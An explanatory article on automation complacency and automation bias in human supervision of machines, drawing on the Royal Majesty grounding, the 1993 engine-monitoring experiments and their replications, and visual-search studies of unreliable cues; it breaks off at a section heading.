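# Automation complacency and operator performance when automation is unreliable

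## The four stages of a task and what complacency means

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires, which usually leads the operator to miss a failure or detect it late. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took up the problem in aviation in the 1970s. It has since appeared wherever someone supervises a machine that is usually right, including on ships' bridges, in hospitals, in cars that steer themselves, and lately among programmers who review AI-written code. The harm an unreliable aid does depends partly on how often it fails and partly on which stage of the task it has taken over. An aid can gather information, interpret it, recommend an action or carry one out, and a failure at each stage leaves the operator in a different position.

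### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

One shipping accident involved all four kinds of work. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the error to an antenna cable in its report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

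About 52 minutes after departure the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose at its connector. Without satellite data the receiver fell back on dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do: it took the last known position and estimated each later one from the ship's heading and speed. These estimates made no correction for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship slowly off to the west-southwest. The satellite fix returned for a moment and then went for good at about 13:11. The ship grounded at 22:25 the next evening, so for some 33 hours the position on the bridge was an estimate that drifted further and further from the truth. (The board's own figure, more than 34 hours, is roughly the length of the whole voyage.)

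The systems that relied on the receiver kept running. The autopilot compared the incorrect position it received with the route the navigator had programmed, then calculated corrections and steered them. The map on the radar screen showed the ship on its track. Raytheon had designed the receiver to flag dead-reckoning data as invalid, but STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag.

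The autopilot ran its own dead reckoning in the background and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But it used the same compass and speed log as the receiver. Once the cable had parted, both positions were estimates from those instruments, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal.

The crew could have checked quite a lot. Throughout those 33 hours, the receiver displayed two abbreviations, SOL and DR, which the officers knew meant it had lost its satellite fix. The characters were small, and the receiver stood in the chart room, away from the main console, but the officers read coordinates off that same display every hour and plotted them on the paper chart. The plotting could not serve as a check, though it looked like one, because the positions on the chart and on the screen came from the same GPS receiver.

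A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the ship's true position at the grounding site, and the board found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The second officer treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because not much more than an hour later the ship passed a buoy about 15 miles from the one he took it for. The board concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, so it could never sound. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have given the bridge as much as 40 minutes' warning.

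The chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck, but glare on the water kept him from checking by eye. The second officer, on the next watch, never saw the second buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had. He testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action.

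The board's finding of probable cause includes the second officer's inaction, but also the watch officers' "overreliance" on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them properly, and the design of the bridge system. The board wrote that the experienced officers who had stopped checking "may have believed" that years of good service from the GPS had made a second source of position unnecessary. An accident inquiry can't establish much more than that, because it has only one crew, testimony given after the fact, and no matching voyage without the automation for comparison.

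### Stages and levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a way to analyze such a system. They used a simple model that divides what a person does in any task into four steps: sensing, perceiving and holding information in working memory, deciding, and responding. A machine can take over some or all of each step, so each step has a matching stage of automation.

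| What the person does | Stage of automation | On the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: picks up signals | Information acquisition | The GPS receiver lost its satellite signal |
| Perception and working memory: combines signals and works out what they mean | Information analysis | The map display and position alarm kept running on the bad position |
| Decision: chooses what to do | Decision and action selection | The autopilot kept choosing corrections from the bad position |
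| Response: does it | Action implementation | The autopilot steered those corrections accurately |

The NTSB wrote three years before the model appeared and did not sort the equipment into these stages. The equipment fits them well but not perfectly, because dead reckoning is a form of inference, so the receiver, whose job was acquisition, was also doing some analysis. Real equipment often spans more than one stage, and the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with critics that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

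A level of automation is how much of a given stage the machine does. For decisions Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-point scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978 on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In paraphrase it runs:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists every option.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
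6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts and reports only if its own rules call for a report.
10. It decides and acts with no reference to the person at all.

The other stages have rougher scales. In information acquisition, a low level might mean moving a sensor to follow a target. A middle level sorts or highlights the incoming items but leaves them all in view, while a high level filters them and shows the person only some. With highlighting, a person can still check the machine against the raw data (the original readings or images the automation works from), whereas filtering hides some of that data and so makes errors harder to catch. In information analysis, a low level extends a trend forward, as when a display predicts an aircraft's path, and a high level combines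 several variables into one value. For action implementation, the paper's example is a photocopier, which may or may not sort, collate and staple the pages automatically.

The level of automation can differ from stage to stage within one system. For example, THAAD, a US missile-defence system, heavily automates acquisition, analysis and decision but leaves a person to execute the chosen action. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had two modes. In navigation mode, it calculated the corrections needed to follow the programmed route and steered them. In course mode, the officer chose the course and the autopilot held it. Steering was automated to much the same degree in both modes, but the officer made more of the decisions in course mode.

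The model was meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far. A designer picks a stage and a provisional level of automation, then considers how that choice will affect people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. Situation awareness is knowing the present state of the system and what it will do next. If the level is acceptable on these criteria, the designer turns to secondary ones, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. Risk is the probability of an error multiplied by the severity of its consequences. If either step reveals a problem, the designer tries another level. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues favoured high automation of acquisition and analysis as long as it stays reliable, and high automation of decisions only where the risk is low.

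The substantive claim is that human performance should come first in deciding what to automate. An engineer who asks only whether a function works will automate it as soon as it does. The Royal Majesty's navigation system had worked for about three years, and in that time the ship's officers had lost the habit of checking it.

Less automation is not always the cure. STN Atlas warned in its manual that a navigator who oversees a faultless system may lose interest, and proposed automating the overseeing as well. The NTSB similarly recommended that bridge systems compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew when the positions differ. In the model's terms, this adds automation of information analysis to address a failure in acquisition.

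Later researchers compare whole systems on a single scale called the degree of automation, which ranks a system higher for automating later stages or for automating a stage at a higher level. A display that recommends a turn ranks higher than one that only shows where other ships are, and an autopilot that makes the turn ranks higher still. The ranking is clear when one system does everything another does and more, but much less clear when one filters information heavily and leaves the decision to the operator while the other does the reverse.

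### Words for reliability, errors and performance

Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation is right, so it depends heavily on what counts as a case. A warning device that never sounds, tested on 100 trials of which 10 contain a real danger, is right 90 times. It is therefore 90 percent reliable, even though it misses every danger. The Royal Majesty's GPS would score very well over three years of voyages, but on its last trip before the grounding it had a satellite fix for about one hour in 34.

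Operators make two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no warning. The officers on the Royal Majesty kept making this error for a day and a half. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning.

Reliance and compliance are the habits behind these errors, and both are sensible when the machine is right. Reliance means taking no action while the automation is silent, and compliance means acting when it gives an alarm or advice. The Royal Majesty's crew did both. On earlier voyages, the GPS signal had sometimes dropped out for a few minutes, which made the radar map jump about and usually set off the position alarm. The officers complied with the alarm by switching the autopilot to its course mode until the signal came back, and they relied on the alarm's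 silence to mean that the position was good. The NTSB suggests that the crew had come to use the alarm instead of the status display it was supposed to back up. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, writing about airliner cockpits in 1980, called this pattern primary/backup inversion.

Performance needs two measures, because automation can improve one and worsen the other. Routine performance is how well the person and machine perform together while the automation works. On an ordinary trip, the Royal Majesty stayed within a couple of hundred metres of its track with one officer at the console. Return-to-manual performance is how well the person does the task unaided after the automation breaks down. At about 22:20 on the night of the accident, the ship veered and the second officer began steering by hand without knowing where he was. The master ran up to the bridge, switched on the second radar,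 saw Nantucket less than 10 miles off and ordered hard right rudder, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

People also tend to do worse at the first automation failure than at later ones, which is called the first-failure effect. A driver whose lane-keeping system has never failed on a bend will probably be slower to notice the first failure than the third. Averaging performance over many failures can hide this effect, even though the first failure may be the only one that matters outside the laboratory.

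### Complacency, bias and trust

The word complacency came into the field through incident reports. In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which let pilots and controllers report their own mistakes in confidence. Its analysts used complacency as one of the categories for sorting the reports. They defined it as self-satisfaction that could lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system was in a satisfactory state. This definition places the cause in the pilot's state of mind and strongly suggests that the pilot is at fault.

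Wiener returned to the word in a 1981 paper, questioning in its title whether the term was useful for air safety. He described complacency as a psychological state marked by a low index of suspicion. This definition is less of a moral judgment, but a state of mind is still hard to observe. An investigator who infers complacency from a crash and then uses it to explain the crash is reasoning in a circle.

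In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey drew a three-part working definition of complacency from the existing research. A person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some standard or optimum requires, and this shortfall observably affects the system's performance, usually because the person misses a failure or catches it late. The definition does not refer to self-satisfaction. Anyone can apply it by comparing a record of what the operator looked at with a standard, though some researchers still doubt that the concept is sound.

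Whether a crew counts as complacent under that definition depends on the standard used. On the Royal Majesty, company rules told officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but did not say how. The master asked for an hourly plot, and the officers made one. They therefore monitored enough by the master's standard, but for the whole voyage they fell far short of the older practice of fixing a position from two independent sources, which was the standard the NTSB used. The NTSB's standard seems the right one, since the master's plot could not have revealed the fault however often the officers drew it. But it is still a choice, and anyone who calls a crew complacent has to state which standard they chose.

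Automation bias is closely related to complacency. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, whose work the NTSB cites, introduced the term in the 1990s for relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency concerns how often a person checks a system over time, while bias concerns how the person uses the aid's output when making a decision, and it can produce errors of commission as well as omission. In the grounding, the officers showed complacency when they failed for hours to notice two abbreviations on a display they were reading from. The chief officer showed bias when he took a radar target for the right buoy because the map showed that a buoy should be there. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and both stem from how people allocate attention, so probably fewer cases belong cleanly to one or the other than the definitions suggest.

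Trust is different from complacency. In a 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. High trust makes inadequate monitoring more likely, but either can occur without the other. One officer may trust the GPS completely and still check it against Loran-C each hour because standing orders require it, while another may deeply distrust it but be too busy to check. A questionnaire can measure how much each officer trusts the receiver, but researchers have to observe what the officers check to find out which one is complacent.

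## The 1993 engine-monitoring experiment

Unlike the Royal Majesty inquiry, a laboratory study can compare many operators who meet the same failures under conditions that differ in one respect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, forty people flew a flight simulation on a personal computer while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. The experimenters counted how many of those missed faults the participants caught. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described the first experiment, which had 24 participants, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy.

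### Three tasks and a monitor

Each participant had three tasks in separate windows of one screen. In the tracking window, the participant used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In the fuel window, the participant ran pumps to keep two main tanks at a set level. The third window showed four temperature and pressure gauges, with pointers that wavered around the middle of the scale. A fault occurred when a pointer began to waver around a different point. There were sixteen faults in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments.

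The participants always did the tracking and the fuel management by hand and left the gauges to the monitor. When the monitor detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. The participant's keys did not work during that time. When the monitor missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. After that, the gauge reset itself, with no message about the miss.

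The monitor performed all four stages of the task. It read the gauges, judged whether a pointer was out of place, chose the correction and made it. It sits at about level seven on the ten-point scale, because it acted without asking and used the red light to report what it had done. Its failures all arose in acquisition or analysis, so the later stages never started. Participants therefore had to notice a fault while a green light was on, and they made an omission error if they relied on the light. They never had to deal with bad advice or a wrong action. The gauges stayed in full view, so a participant who kept watching them could have caught every failure.

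Reliability in this experiment means the share of faults that the monitor detected. For some participants, it detected 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5 percent), leaving two for the participant to detect. For others, it detected 9 of 16 (56.25 percent), leaving seven. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Everyone worked for four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters switched the monitor off for the last 20 minutes of the fourth to simulate a total failure.

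The experimenters told all participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the monitor would handle the gauges. They added that the monitor was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. These instructions drew attention away from the gauges, which probably lowered detection for everyone. The instructions can't explain a difference between groups, since every group heard the same ones.

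Parasuraman and his co-authors expected the people with an unchanging monitor to do worse. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed idea of a thing when they first meet it in a routine setting and rarely revisit that idea. A monitor that behaves the same way in every ten-minute period gives them no reason to revisit it.

### How many failures people caught

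Participants whose monitor had constant reliability caught about 33 percent of the faults it missed, while those whose monitor varied in reliability caught about 82 percent. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but they did in each of the eleven that followed. When the monitor shut off altogether, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the varying-reliability group.

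Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several simple explanations. Both groups had detected faults equally well by hand during practice, and they responded equally fast. How rarely participants had to step in also didn't seem to matter, because those who had to catch two faults per block did about as badly as those who had to catch seven. This last comparison is the weakest, since the 24 participants were split across four subgroups and a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

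In the second experiment, the participants had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly all the failures, and it made no difference whether the monitor's reliability was constant or varied. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them when they had other tasks to do as well.

That control also helps explain an earlier result. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, describes a 1989 study by Thackray and Touchstone in which people did a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, with or without an aid that warned of collisions. The aid failed once early and once late. If complacency builds up over time, people should have responded more slowly to the second failure, but they responded faster. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh attributed this to the short session and to monitoring being the only task.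 The session length is not a convincing explanation, because their own four sessions also add up to two hours, but their single-task experiment supports the other explanation.

### What the person and the monitor missed together

The table applies the detection rates above to 100 faults to show how well the person and the monitor perform together. Their combined performance is not necessarily poor, even though the person misses two-thirds of the monitor's failures.

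| Monitor | Monitor catches | Person catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5 percent | 88 | 4 | 8 |
| Constant, 56.25 percent | 56 | 15 | 29 |
| Varying, 72 percent on average | 72 | 23 | 5 |

Out of 100 faults, the better constant monitor misses about 12. The person catches a third of those, so 8 go undetected. A person working without a monitor, while still doing the other two tasks, would have to find 92 faults in 100 to match that result, but only 71 to match the result with the worse constant monitor. Parasuraman and colleagues describe manual detection as high in both groups. If it was 80 in 100, people would miss about 12 fewer faults with the better monitor than without one, and about 9 more with the worse monitor.

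A complacent operator with a good aid can therefore outperform an attentive operator without one. The people in the top row missed most of what the experimenters had asked them to catch, but they and the aid together still probably did better than they could have done by hand.

These calculations assume the same one-third rate for both constant monitors, which the 1992 analysis suggests but does not prove. They treat every missed fault as equally serious, though engineers would not. They also use performance in ten minutes of manual practice to estimate performance over two hours of manual work, though people tend to get worse at watching gauges over that time. The figure for the varying monitor assumes that people were equally alert during its more and less reliable periods.

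The bottom row is unexpected. The varying monitor caught fewer faults than the better constant one, yet fewer got past the monitor and operator together. Parasuraman and colleagues found the same pattern in their own combined scores, and the gap widened after the monitor shut down. A designer therefore can't predict how well a person and a machine will do together from the machine's reliability alone, though it wouldn't be sensible to build an erratic monitor just to keep people alert.

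Parasuraman and colleagues also suggested that complacency could still limit operators' performance after a monitor failed completely, even if it had been at least 99 percent reliable. Such a monitor would miss at most one fault in 100 during normal running, so the operator would rarely have to step in, and the harm from complacency would come almost entirely when the monitor stopped working.

### Where the attention went

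The usual explanation is that participants shift their attention to the manual tasks. If they neglect the joystick, they see the target slide away at once, and if they neglect the pumps, a tank is soon at the wrong level. Neglecting the gauges has no visible result, because the monitor handles most faults and the rest vanish after ten seconds.

Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and recognised any fault on display would catch a third of the ten-second faults, which is about what the constant group caught. Catching 82 percent would require a glance roughly every 12 seconds. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody measured the intervals in 1993, and with wavering pointers one glance may not have been enough.

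A separate experiment in the 1992 report fits this account. Participants monitored the gauges themselves, and they responded to faults faster and perhaps a little more accurately when the computer took over tracking or fuel management. The benefit faded with practice, presumably because the tasks became less demanding.

One result from the main experiment fits poorly with the idea that people have a fixed amount of attention. The people who caught 82 percent of failures should have done worse on the manual tasks, yet they tracked the target and managed the fuel as well as the others did. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that this group had not drawn effort away from those tasks. An informal look at video of the participants' eyes also showed no clear difference between the groups. Perhaps everyone had some attention to spare and the constant group left it unused, or perhaps the tracking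 and fuel scores were too coarse to show a small loss. Deciding between these explanations required measuring where people looked.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a scheme in which pilots share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. An aid warned the controllers of pairs of aircraft on course for a conflict. When the aid worked properly, the controllers did better and had a lighter mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were with no aid. Eye-movement records showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. The display held the raw data they needed, which suggests that these professionals missed the conflict for much the same reason as the volunteers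 with the gauges. This is only a correlation, though, and the controllers who looked less may have differed in other ways.

A team at the University of Toronto repeated the 1993 experiment with an eye tracker, using 24 new participants and the same reliability rates. The participants whose monitor had a constant reliability of 87.5 percent again caught the fewest failures. They also went longer between looks at the gauges than the other participants, and across all participants longer gaps went with fewer detections (a correlation of −.57). Tracking and fuel scores again did not differ between groups. This is fairly good evidence that people can look at a display less without doing visibly better on their other tasks.

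Two of the Toronto results do not fit the original account well. The gaps between looks grew for the first half-hour and then shrank towards those of the other groups, but if steady automation slowly lulls people, they should look less and less often. And the people with the constant 56 percent monitor caught about as many failures as those with the varying ones. The 1993 results had suggested that constancy mattered and the level of reliability did not, but in Toronto detection suffered only when reliability was both constant and high. If people catch 82 percent of what a 56 percent monitor misses, about 8 faults in 100 get through instead of 29, no more than with the better monitor. The Toronto team suspected a difference in procedure that the published accounts of the original did not record. With six people in each condition, the discrepancy could also be due to chance.

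The Toronto team was cautious about the word "complacency" too. The researcher Neville Moray had objected that even a person who samples the gauges in the best possible way will miss some faults, and that nobody had worked out what that way was. The argument that infrequent checking can be rational comes up again with the space-station simulator.

Eye movements also don't show whether a person has taken in a fault they are looking at. In a 1997 experiment that Prinzel describes, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, and people with a constant monitor still missed failures. The same year, Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking window, so that anyone following the target had them in their line of sight, but this did not solve the problem either. Better placement can bring a display into view, but the operator may still be thinking about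 something else. The officers of the Royal Majesty were in a similar position when they read coordinates each hour from a display that also showed SOL and DR.

### Rarer failures, pilots and practice

A monitor that misses two faults every ten minutes would soon be removed from a real cockpit. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a more realistic case, in which the monitor failed only once in a session. People who had other tasks to do were poor at detecting the failure, and fewer of them noticed it when it came late in the session than when it came early. This matters for the joint score because an operator who meets only one failure has no earlier ones to learn from. The participants in 1993 could learn from the first few faults that the monitor was fallible.

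Most of the volunteers in these studies were not pilots, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. In the studies behind that conclusion, pilots showed the same pattern as the students, and extra time on the tasks did not remove it. Practice makes the joystick and the pumps easier to handle but gives people no new reason to doubt the monitor. The space-station experiments tested a different remedy, training that includes automation failures.

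Telling operators when the automation is likely to fail does seem to help. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, the Toronto researchers Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told new participants how the monitor's reliability depended on the situation. Detection rose significantly under constant, highly reliable automation, where it had been worst, apparently because people divided their attention more efficiently. The 1993 participants had heard only that the monitor was not completely reliable, which gave them no indication of when to check it.

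### Individual differences and trust

Some people caught far more failures than others under the same conditions, and researchers hoped to identify the complacent ones in advance. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman wrote the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about attitudes to everyday automation. In one subgroup of participants, people with higher scores detected fewer failures (r = −.42). Scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in detection within that subgroup, too little for an airline to use them to select pilots.

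It is also unclear what the scale measures. *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) reports that the scale correlates at .60 with an older questionnaire on proneness to boredom and at .71 with another on everyday lapses of attention. The original researchers took the overlap as evidence that personality affects who becomes complacent. It could equally mean that the scale mostly picks out people who are easily bored and absent-minded, with or without automation. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) present a newer scale for a general tendency to be complacent, which they treat as similar to trust but distinct from it.

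Confidence in one's own monitoring may also matter. Prinzel found that self-confident people were less prone to complacency, but also more limited in how they managed their workload and more prone to other hazardous states of mind. In the Toronto replication, the people with the constant 87.5 percent monitor had the least confidence in their monitoring, perhaps because they suspected, correctly, that they were missing things.

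Trust in the automation could help explain poor monitoring. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had suggested that it rises and falls with the automation's record, but they did not measure it. The Toronto team asked participants to rate their trust after every session. The ratings did not differ between the groups, though with so few people the test had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. Individuals who trusted the monitor more tended to look at the gauges less often (r = .34 between trust and the gap between looks) and catch fewer failures (r = −.39). Trust therefore seems to explain some of the variation between people, but the ratings don't explain why one group did so much worse than another.

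A newer study of professionals found an even weaker link between trust and use of automation. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 active-duty military aviators a later version of the same set of tasks. The aviators could hand any of four subtasks to automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable, either on their own initiative or when the computer prompted them. Their general readiness to trust technology predicted how much they said they trusted this system, but neither measure predicted how they used it. They followed the prompts more when their workload was high. The tasks they handed over on their own initiative were mostly tracking and fuel management, which need constant adjustment.

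Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of trust, and Ranes and colleagues measured how people used automation, not how well they caught its failures. Still, their result agrees with the attention account in that the demands of the moment predicted behaviour better than the aviators' stated attitudes did. A safety manager who surveys crews about trust could easily miss the crews who are too busy to check the automation.

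### Returning the task for a while

If people stop attending to a task once it is automated, a designer could occasionally return the task to them. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using the same combination of tracking, fuel management and automated gauges over three half-hour sessions. Under one rule, every participant took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session before automated monitoring resumed. Under the other, only participants whose monitoring had become poor did so. Both rules improved the detection of later failures.

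The second rule leaves alert people undisturbed, but it needs a running measure of how well each person monitors, while the first needs only a clock. In a simulator, the experimenter knows about every fault and can count the misses. On a real flight deck, a system that could detect the faults it had missed would not need the pilot to catch them, so a designer would have to plant artificial faults or track the pilot's eyes to measure monitoring.

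In the other experiment in the 1992 report, participants alternated every ten minutes between doing a task by hand and leaving it to the computer. After four rounds, they showed no significant loss in performance when they resumed manual control. The groups had only six people each and the automated periods were short, so the finding provides little evidence about how well a pilot would fly by hand after a month without doing so.

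It is less certain why the ten minutes of manual work help. Manual work may restore the habit of looking at the gauges, or it may remind people that the gauges matter. Bagheri and Jamieson improved monitoring with information alone, so a reminder may explain part of the benefit. The follow-up in the 1996 experiment ended with the third session, so it is unclear how often an operator would need to repeat the manual work.

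## Visual search with unreliable location cues

The 1993 engine monitor automated all four stages, so its failures can't show whether it matters which stage goes wrong. Researchers can separate two of the stages with visual search, in which a person looks for a target among many similar objects and then decides what to do about it. A machine can automate information acquisition by marking the target's probable location while leaving every object in view. Or it can automate the decision by recommending what to do, as a cockpit display does when it commands an action instead of showing the aircraft's status.

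### Where to look and whether to fire

In 2002, Scott Galster, Robert Bolia and Raja Parasuraman compared a cue that showed where a target was with one that advised "fire" or "no fire". Their 24 participants searched displays containing 10 to 30 distractors (objects that were not the target) with either cue or both at once. The cues were right 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time.

The location cue improved performance at every reliability, even when it was wrong half the time. The firing advice alone helped little. Together, the two cues worsened performance at 50 percent reliability. Galster and colleagues inferred from accuracy that participants had become complacent and relied on the cues instead of searching, but they did not measure how participants searched.

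### What a cue is worth when it is right half the time

Some of this pattern would appear even if every participant used the cues perfectly. The standard model of a difficult search assumes a person checks one object at a time and stops at the target. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) gives the average search time as a + nT/2, where n is the number of non-target objects, T is the time it takes to reject one of them, and a is the time it takes to confirm the target and respond. A perfect location cue reduces the search to a single object and the time to a + T.

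Suppose a display holds 20 objects and one is the target. Without a cue, a person checks 10.5 objects on average. With a marker that is right half the time, the person checks the marked object first, and half the time the search ends there. Otherwise 19 objects remain, and the person finds the target after checking 10 of those on average, or 11 in all. The average with the marker is therefore 6 objects. A marker would be worthless only if it were right one time in 20, because a marker placed at random would be right just as often.

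Suppose the machine's firing advice is right half the time, and half the trials contain a target. In 100 trials, the machine advises "fire" on 25 of the 50 trials with a target and on 25 of the 50 without one. When a person sees "fire", the chance of a target is still one in two, so the advice gives them no more information than a coin toss would.

The table extends the example to the other two reliability levels. Information is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The location columns apply to trials that contain a target.

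| Reliability | Objects checked with a location cue | Information in the location cue | Information in the firing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 10.5 | none | none |
| 50 percent | 6 | 1.2 bits | none |
| 70 percent | 4 | 2.2 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 90 percent | 2 | 3.4 bits | 0.5 bits |

Equal reliability therefore doesn't make two cues equally useful. Even perfect firing advice would carry only one bit of information, less than the location cue carries when it is wrong half the time. Bits don't translate directly into usefulness, since perfect firing advice would settle the decision, while a person given a perfect marker would still have to look and decide. But the cues in the experiment were equally reliable and carried very different amounts of information, so the location cue's advantage is weak evidence that people cope better with failures in acquisition than with failures in decision-making.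 A fairer test would set each cue's accuracy halfway between guessing and perfection. With 20 objects, the marker would be right about 52 percent of the time and the advice 75 percent.

Addleman and Störmer (2026), in *Cue informativeness modulates attention benefits for both target and distractor cueing*, report that a cue's informativeness affects how much it helps, both for cues about the target and for cues about what to ignore. Their example is a target's likely colour, so the work supports the general principle more than any particular figure for location cues.

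The cues also differ in how much work it takes to check them. A person can tell whether a location marker is right by looking once at the marked object. To confirm that "no fire" is right, they have to check all 20 objects, which is the search the advice was supposed to spare them. A busy person can therefore use a location cue and verify it with little effort, but has to choose between following firing advice and doing the whole search themselves.

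The number of checks a cue saves depends on the display. A cue that marks a quarter of the screen instead of one object, and is right half the time, reduces the average number of objects checked from 10.5 to 8. Marking a single object saves more checks when the display has more objects. At 50 percent reliability, it saves about 2 checks among 11 objects and about 7 among 31.

### Trials without a target

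When there is no target, no location is correct, so a location cue's reliability on those trials depends on how reliability is defined. If a marker appears on every trial, it must point at a distractor whenever the target is absent. If half of all trials contain a target and the marker is right on half of those, it points at a target on only a quarter of all trials. The person also has to check all 20 objects to rule out a target. Averaged over trials with and without a target, the marker reduces the search only from about 15 objects to 13.

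If the experimenter instead withholds the marker when there is no target, its appearance alone shows that a target is present. The location cue is then as informative as perfect advice about whether to fire, even if it points to the wrong place. Comparing the stages would attribute to acquisition some benefit that belongs to the decision stage. People did better with the location cue whichever definition applies, but the definition affects how much that result can show about the stages.

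### Why two cues might do harm

A lack of information can't explain the harm from the combined cues, because someone with both cues at 50 percent reliability could ignore the firing advice and do as well as with the location cue alone. If people did worse, they must have used the advice badly or been hindered by having it on the screen.

Complacency is a plausible explanation, but accuracy can't establish it. Three imaginary participants could each answer 75 percent of trials correctly for different reasons, on displays where a marker always appears and half the trials contain a target. Anna checks only the marked object and answers "no fire" if it isn't the target, so she misses half the targets and gets everything else right. Ben searches thoroughly on half the trials and follows the worthless advice on the rest. Carla checks every object on every trial but finds the objects hard to tell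 apart, and the conflicting cues distract her. Only Anna and Ben monitor too little, but telling the three apart would require a record of where they looked or how long they took.

### What people miss beside a correct cue

A location cue can also do harm even when it is correct. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, asked 16 people, half of them army personnel, to search for targets in hilly terrain projected on the walls around them. Participants wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and showed an arrow, which was always correct, pointing towards every tank and half of the land mines, but never towards a soldier. One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, which never had a cue. The experimenters told participants to give the device priority over everything else, and made it stand out more from the terrain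 than the other targets did.

The arrow greatly shortened the search for mines, and people found nearly all the mines with or without it. They found the nuclear device much less often, 72 percent of the time when it appeared near a soldier with no arrow pointing to him and only 53 percent when it appeared near a tank with an arrow pointing to it. The device was never more than 15 degrees from the other target, so the arrow had brought people's gaze close to the device.

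Yeh and colleagues call this cognitive tunnelling, meaning that the cue draws attention to one object and away from its surroundings. The rarity of the device seems to have mattered at least as much, because people missed more than a quarter of the devices even without a cue nearby. The comparison also has two weaknesses. Arrows always marked tanks and never soldiers, so the difference could be partly due to the objects themselves. Each trial also ended when the person reported one object, so a quick find left less time to notice anything else, whereas a scout in the field could report the tank and keep looking.

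People in this experiment fell short of the standard in their instructions even though the arrow had not failed, since nobody had promised that it would point out nuclear devices. Computer prompts on medical images carry a similar risk, because a doctor who goes straight to the marked spot may miss an unmarked tumour.

Less reliable cues may reduce this neglect. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people noticed more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cueing was only partly reliable. In the engine-gauge task, people also caught more failures when the monitor's reliability varied. In both cases, people seem to have monitored more widely when they had reason to doubt the automation.

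### Wrong arrows in a headset

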